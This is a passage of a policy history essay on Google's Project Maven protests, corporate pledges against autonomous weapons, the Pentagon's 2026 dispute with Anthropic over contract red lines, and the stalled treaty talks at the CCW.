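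"Non-offensive" is accurate only for the software itself, which draws boxes around objects such as trucks. The Intercept had reported that intelligence analysts were already using Maven for drone strikes against Islamic State.

### The employees and the academics

Google's staff had been arguing about Maven since late February, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. On 4 April, The New York Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Pichai. The number of signatures later passed 4,600, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*.

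Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the full text of the employees' letter. The employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel Maven immediately and to enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology".

This demand was much wider than Wareham's. It would rule out software for drones under a human pilot's constant control, which the campaign does not seek to ban. But the employees did not mention a treaty, and much of their argument concerned Google's brand, recruiting and users' trust.

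Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist in those tasks. The truck example supports their argument, since Greene's control over what Google built did not extend to what the Pentagon later connected it to.

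In May about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) calls these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do this work, and several complained that executives had stopped listening. One realised they could no longer recommend the company to anyone.

ICRAC, the association of scholars that co-founded the campaign, published a letter of support on 14 May. Peter Asaro, Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani wrote it, and 1,179 people had signed by 25 June, including Mary-Anne Williams, the Sydney roboticist who had doubted in 2017 that anyone could enforce a ban.

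ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* explains how Maven might lead to autonomous weapons. As commanders came to trust the detector, they would be tempted to weaken or drop human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. The academics argued that it would then be only "a short step" to drones that kill without supervision.

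That is a prediction about how commanders will behave, and Cukor would have disputed it. The academics' other argument, against "signature strikes", does not depend on it. In these strikes, the United States kills people because their behaviour, seen from the air, fits a pattern. The academics wrote that neither more accurate image analysis nor a human analyst would make this practice lawful or fair.

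ICRAC asked Google to end the contract, to develop no military technology, and to keep users' personal data out of military operations. It also asked Google to support a ban on autonomous weapons and to promise to take no part in making, selling or using them. That promise is worded almost identically to the pledge FLI released two months later.

### Google's decision and its principles

On 1 June Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's report that Greene told the meeting the backlash had been "terrible for the company". According to The Intercept (2018), executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year. If so, Google gave up much more than the American companies that had renounced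 landmines.

However, Google did not cancel the work, which was due to continue until March 2019. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that the company "honors its contracts".

Google published its AI principles on 7 June, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

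| | Wareham, March | Employees, April | ICRAC, May | Google, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Explain it | Cancel it immediately | End the contract | No renewal after March 2019 |
| Company policy | No work aimed at fully autonomous weapons | No "warfare technology", ever | No military technology and no part in autonomous weapons | No AI for weapons, but other military work continues |
| Treaty | Support one publicly | No request | Support efforts to ban the weapons | No position |

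Google largely granted Wareham's request for a company policy, and the clause went further than she had asked by covering weapons that people control as well as autonomous ones. Greene's post explained Maven a little further, describing it as "low-res object identification" in drone video. Google did not grant Wareham's request on the treaty.

It is doubtful that the weapons clause would have ruled out Maven itself. Google could have argued that the detector's principal purpose was to find vehicles, and that it did not "directly" facilitate injury because an analyst and a pilot came in between. The word "implementation" supports the opposite reading, given how the Pentagon used the results. But Greene wrote that Google would complete the contract in a way consistent with the principles, so the company evidently thought at least some Maven work was compatible with them. Google had also said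 it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, and it removed the clause in 2025.

In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, Castelino (2018) thought it unclear whether the principles would prevent another project like Maven, and quoted Wareham as saying that the campaign "welcomes Google's pledge". Amnesty International, a member of the campaign, still wanted Google to support a ban, and wrote in Common Dreams (2018) that this would help Google rebuild trust with its staff and the public.

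### Who changed Google's mind

The employees deserve most of the credit for ending the contract. Google had defended Maven against outside critics for three months, and Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) reported in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that it decided not to renew the contract hoping to head off a staff rebellion. Journalists turned an argument that began inside Google into the bad publicity that Greene complained about. The academics' influence is hard to separate from that of the resignations, since both became public in mid-May, but Google presumably found professors easier to ignore than its own engineers.

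The campaign seems to have had less influence than the protest. Wareham wrote to Google three weeks before the employees' letter became public, and on 7 June Google's staff sent her the principles and thanked her for her input. But a week before she wrote, a Google spokesperson had told Gizmodo that the company was working on "policies and safeguards", and Greene said that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract. Google would therefore probably have published some policy anyway, and the protest is more likely to have made it stricter.

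In *Rise of the tech workers*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots credits the employees with "contributing directly" to Google's promise and congratulates them on being named the 2018 Arms Control Person of the Year.

### The case against withdrawal

Robert Work, who had founded Maven as deputy defence secretary, criticised Google at a conference in Washington on 26 June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* reports him saying that the Pentagon had deliberately started with "the absolute least objectionable thing". Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official Alarmed About Google Retreat From AI Plan* (2018) quotes his admission that Maven "might wind up with us taking a shot, but it could easily save lives". Work thought the software could help prevent terrorist attacks and mistaken American strikes, and that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves"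 by refusing to help.

*Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (Breaking Defense, 2018) reports that Work also accused Google of indirectly helping the Chinese military through its ventures in China. If he was right, Google was inconsistent, but it could have fixed that by leaving China.

Allen had made a more careful case for Maven the previous December. He argued that Russia and China were racing to adapt AI for war, and that the Pentagon had sensibly begun with a task in which occasional mistakes would not be disastrous. But he also acknowledged that drone video can help determine whether someone is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack. So Maven's defenders and critics both expected the software to contribute to strikes, but disagreed about whether it would improve them.

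After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the victims would have lived if nobody had delayed the use of AI on drone video. The claim holds only if better software would have recognised the civilians in time and commanders would have acted on that information. Google's departure also explains only part of any delay, since its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until 2019 and the Pentagon kept using them for a while afterwards.

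"People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how," a Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson. Kraus thinks this is easy to dispute if taken literally, because software can spot civilians whom people miss. But he accepts that efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, so the effect on total civilian deaths is uncertain. Stuart Russell had raised the same objection to the claim that autonomous weapons would reduce casualties, and it applies equally when a person approves each strike.

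Critics of the withdrawal could also point out that it did not stop Maven, because other companies were willing to do the work. The employees had already answered that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement did not make Maven less risky for Google, and that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. This is a good reason for Google to stay out, but it does little to protect people from drone strikes. Still, the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* describes the Pentagon as "reeling" from Google's rejection.

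### Tech workers at the United Nations

The campaign soon brought the protesters to Geneva. On 28 August 2018 Amr Gaber, a Google software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, addressed the campaign's briefing for CCW delegates. Gaber described tech workers' concerns about military, police and surveillance uses of their work. Laura Nolan, a tech worker from Dublin, spoke at the November briefing after writing in the Financial Times about growing dissent at technology companies.

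The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press release *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018) lists Google's new principles among the reasons for states to start negotiating. In it, Wareham said that "nothing less than a ban treaty" would effectively constrain autonomy in weapons. After Munich, she had made a similar point about voluntary statements.

Liz O'Sullivan came to the campaign from Clarifai, a startup that also worked on Maven. In January 2019 she wrote to ask its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, to sign a pledge against autonomous weapons. She recalls in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019) that Zeiler told a company-wide meeting he was willing to sell such technology to the government, and that she resigned. She also refused to work for any company involved in Maven, a stricter position than Wareham had asked Google to take.

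O'Sullivan added a practical reason to expect the "short step" that ICRAC feared. A drone pilot needs a video link, and an enemy can jam it. The person who is supposed to make the decision then can't make it, so generals have a strong incentive to build a drone that can complete its mission without human control.

She joined ICRAC, spoke at the UN and went with the campaign's disarmament experts to meetings with diplomats, where she explained how the systems work. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments* quoted her alongside Wareham and Jody Williams. In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, O'Sullivan says that a treaty would have to be "auditable and enforceable". Her experience suggests that this would be difficult. She wrote that Maven might have been for counting things or for guiding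 autonomous drones, and that a tech worker had "absolutely no way" to tell.

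## Company commitments and their reversals, 2018 to 2026

Wareham approached Amazon as well as Google about autonomous weapons. In spring 2018 Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called such weapons "genuinely scary" and suggested a treaty to regulate them. Wareham wrote to welcome his remarks and asked Amazon to promise not to help develop the weapons and to endorse a ban. Amazon did not reply, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Unlike Bezos's remarks, a written promise might have complicated the company's military business.

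In May the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots publicly asked Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Google, for the same two things. Google published its AI principles in June. In October it said it would not bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, reportedly because the work might conflict with those principles. Google also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than that figure suggests.

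### PAX rates fifty companies

In 2019, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and a member of the campaign, surveyed 50 companies in 12 countries. It asked whether each company developed technology relevant to autonomous weapons, worked on relevant military projects, and had committed not to contribute to the weapons. PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* gives the results, and Klare's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (2019) reports where some of the best-known companies placed.

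| Rating | Companies | What it meant | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 7 | A clear commitment that its technology will not go into autonomous weapons | Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs |
| Medium concern | 22 | Military work, but the company denied that it involved autonomous weapons or did not answer | Apple, Facebook, IBM |
| High concern | 21 | Relevant technology and military work, without a commitment | Amazon, Intel, Microsoft |

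PAX rated companies mostly on what they said. Google told PAX that it had carried out more than 100 internal reviews of projects and deals under its principles, but outsiders could not check them. More usefully, VisionLabs, which makes recognition software, told PAX that it forbids military use in its contracts and monitors what its partners build. Clearpath's 2014 promise had no such check on customers.

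Another weakness of these commitments is that they may not carry over when a company is sold. SoftBank, which owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics at the time, told PAX that it had no intention of developing technology that could be used for military purposes. It later sold Boston Dynamics to Hyundai, which had made no such promise and had a subsidiary in the arms business.

### Wareham's departures

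Wareham stepped down as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in March 2021, when she moved back to New Zealand. She described the move as long planned and hastened by the pandemic. The campaign's own staff took over her role, guided by the British group Article 36, according to the campaign's *Annual Report 2020* (2022).

Wareham stayed at Human Rights Watch, where her articles on autonomous weapons from 2021 to 2023 mainly covered governments' positions. By January 2026 she had left, and Human Rights Watch now lists her as a former deputy director of its crisis, conflict and arms division. The most important company reversals came after her time as coordinator, so the responses came from Human Rights Watch and others.

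### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and the Chinese firm Unitree, promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others do so. People had been posting videos of guns strapped to robots that anyone could buy. Crowe's *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (2022) reprints the text, in which the companies also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and look for technical features that would make misuse harder.

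This went further than the campaign's standard in that it also covered robots whose guns a person controls remotely. But it applied to only one class of robot, and the companies added that they were "not taking issue" with existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse of the robots but, unlike Clearpath eight years earlier, did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

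Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, but pointed out that its signers could still work with armies and police on other kinds of robot. She also noted that Hyundai Rotem, which like Boston Dynamics is a Hyundai subsidiary, was developing a walking robot with "unmanned weapon systems" for counter-terrorism and had based a different military robot on Boston Dynamics' Spot. The letter did not bind Hyundai Rotem, and it did not require Boston Dynamics to disclose any help it gave with Hyundai Rotem's weapons work.

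### Google drops its weapons clause

Google's management was less willing to give in to protesters in 2024 than it had been in 2018. In April 2024 it fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technology meant mainly to injure people. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" instead.

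An employee could have cited the old clause to argue that Google must refuse a particular product. The new wording might still exclude some autonomous weapons, but Google could build a weapon if it judged the human oversight appropriate and the use lawful.

Demis Hassabis, who had signed the researchers' 2015 letter and 2018 pledge, explained the change in a post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Robert Work had made a similar argument against Google's withdrawal from Maven. This is a reason to work with the Pentagon, but Google's old principles already allowed plenty of military work, and Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why Google also had to drop its ban on weapons.

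Parul Koul, a Google engineer who led the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had dropped its commitment without consulting employees or the public. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch argued that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law, much as Wareham had argued in 2018. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, also criticised the reversal, as Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

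### Maven after Google

By then Maven was much larger than when Google left it. Its main contractor is now Palantir, a data-analysis company that did not answer PAX's survey. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images and other data on one map, where officers can pick out targets and pass them to the units that would attack. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

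People still approve the targets, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the campaign's definition. But CSET reported in 2024 that an army corps using Maven had roughly matched the output of an Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of 2,000. If each person handles a hundred times as much work, they may not be able to examine each target carefully. The 2018 protesters' fear that human review would become a formality now looks more reasonable.

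### Anthropic refuses two uses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still ruled out two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans.

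In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the wording.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
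- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", having announced the decision on the day of the deadline.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The word "lawful" does not exclude autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them and US policy has required only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed even that requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the memo also describes future uses of AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding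 a target to attacking it.

Anthropic's position is weaker than the campaign's. The company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a more reliable model could remove. The campaign holds that a machine should not make the decision however reliable it is. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) finds that Anthropic's stance fits the CCW talks' emphasis on human involvement, but that the company did not publicly refer to those talks. In the terms of Wareham's 2018 letter to Google, Anthropic had a company policy but was not campaigning for a treaty.

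### OpenAI and Google sign

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. It said the deal protected the same two red lines, although it had accepted "any lawful use". The contract language OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

If the Pentagon drops its requirement for human judgement, the autonomous weapons clause in OpenAI's contract may no longer prohibit anything. Turner reports that some analysts found wide loopholes in the contract. They seem to be right about autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon can rewrite the policy that the clause depends on. OpenAI might still refuse to help, but its published contract language gives it little basis for doing so.

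Max Tegmark had praised Anthropic and OpenAI that day for insisting on meaningful human control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he also warned that people's safety and rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to put the red lines into law.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a public letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought executives would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but might listen to a few people who were hard to replace. He therefore addressed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. The petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the red lines, and about 250 colleagues signed it within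 a day or two.

Dean publicly backed Anthropic by signing a court brief. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to policy staff. At the end of April, news broke that Google had signed a contract anyway. By Turner's account, it had no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI, and its terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Turner resigned. This is one participant's version, and Dean may have done more than Turner knew. Turner acknowledges that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations.

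Turner had also asked Stuart Russell, who had the idea for the 2015 letter, for a public statement. At a conference in Paris two days before Anthropic's deadline, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of the company an "extortion racket". But when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell answered, "It seems like that's up to them." Russell's association for safe AI had promised to poll its members on a statement but never did.

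The employees had less leverage than in 2018, when Google could leave Maven without any threat of punishment and risked a staff rebellion if it stayed. In 2026 the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a company that refused, and Google's competitors were already signing. The petition to Dean was also much smaller than the one against Maven, though Turner collected its signatures quickly and from a narrower group.

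### What the signers' companies do now

None of this proves that Google DeepMind, Hassabis or Dean broke the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that Google's models select targets in such a weapon, and a general-purpose model on a Pentagon network may only summarise reports. The pledge does not define "support", so its signers can argue that selling the model does not count. But if Turner is right about the contract, Google has given up its means of preventing the use that DeepMind pledged not to support.

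Elon Musk signed both letters and the pledge. His company xAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and accepted the "lawful use" terms in February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline. The contract permits work that the pledge forbids, but that does not show that xAI has done it.

Eric Schmidt had signed none of these texts, but he told the Munich conference in 2018 that AI was too error-prone for "life decisions". Companies that Schmidt leads now supply Ukraine with the Bumblebee, a drone that can complete an attack by itself once a human has selected the target, according to Transformer. The Bumblebee falls outside the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person chooses the target, but it would meet that definition if an engineer let the software choose. It is also similar to the jam-proof drone that Liz O'Sullivan predicted in 2019.

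### The case in the courts

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) also reports the government's argument that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware.

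The federal appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the other designation, partly because it thought Anthropic's interests "seem primarily financial in nature", MeriTalk reports. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

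Katsas's worry is reasonable, since a commander needs to know that software will work during an attack. But a contract that forbids a use is different from a model that stops working in the middle of one, and the Pentagon could have dealt with either problem by buying from another company. The worry seems a weaker justification for Hegseth's further order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked both that order and Trump's government-wide ban.

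On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it.

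Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of its contract. Most earlier commitments had cost companies little. A company considering a similar refusal now has to allow for the risk that the customer may try to punish it as well as leave.

### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

States could settle the question for every supplier, but the CCW has moved slowly. At its previous review conference, in 2021, states failed to agree on negotiations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, for using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage".

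By the time experts met in Geneva in September 2026, the talks had produced a detailed draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and set out what human control should involve. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon. Commanders would limit its types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, only a human could change its targets or mission, and someone would be able to deactivate it. Bonnie Docherty listed these elements in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states to adopt the draft and begin negotiations.

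The draft largely answers the old complaint that nobody would define meaningful human control. It addresses Paul Scharre's worry about missiles that search too widely for too long, though states would still have to set the limits. Docherty also wanted the draft to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but was content to leave that to the negotiations.

The review conference in November did not agree to start them, despite the clear majority in favour, and the states settled for more talks.
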